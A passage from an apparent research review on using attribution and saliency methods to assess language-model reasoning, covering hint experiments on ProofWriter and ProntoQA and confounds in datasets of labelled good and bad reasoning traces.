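These findings rely on an attribution method, so some of the doubts about saliency apply to them too. Li and colleagues found some further support when they gave the model the top-ranked statements as hints and asked it to reason again. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.0% on ProofWriter, a gain of 14 questions out of 500, but did not change on ProntoQA. On both datasets, the new reasoning was closer to the reference solutions.

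A strong flow from the question to the answer can therefore accompany poor reasoning. *METER* found that this flow was stronger for right answers, but the model in that study wrote no reasoning, so the result concerns only the answer. A classifier that treated the same flow as a sign of good reasoning could approve traces in which the model ignored a flawed argument. The opposite problem also occurs. In the rhombus problem that Xu and colleagues describe, the model built consistently on a wrong assumption, and the saliency looked good.

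Labelling individual steps would reveal both problems, but only if the labelled groups don't differ in other ways. Some of the traces that Yuan and colleagues labelled "bad" may only have lacked a recognisable answer, and in Noël's main comparison, people wrote all the valid proofs and models wrote all the invalid ones. A score can separate such groups without detecting any errors in reasoning.
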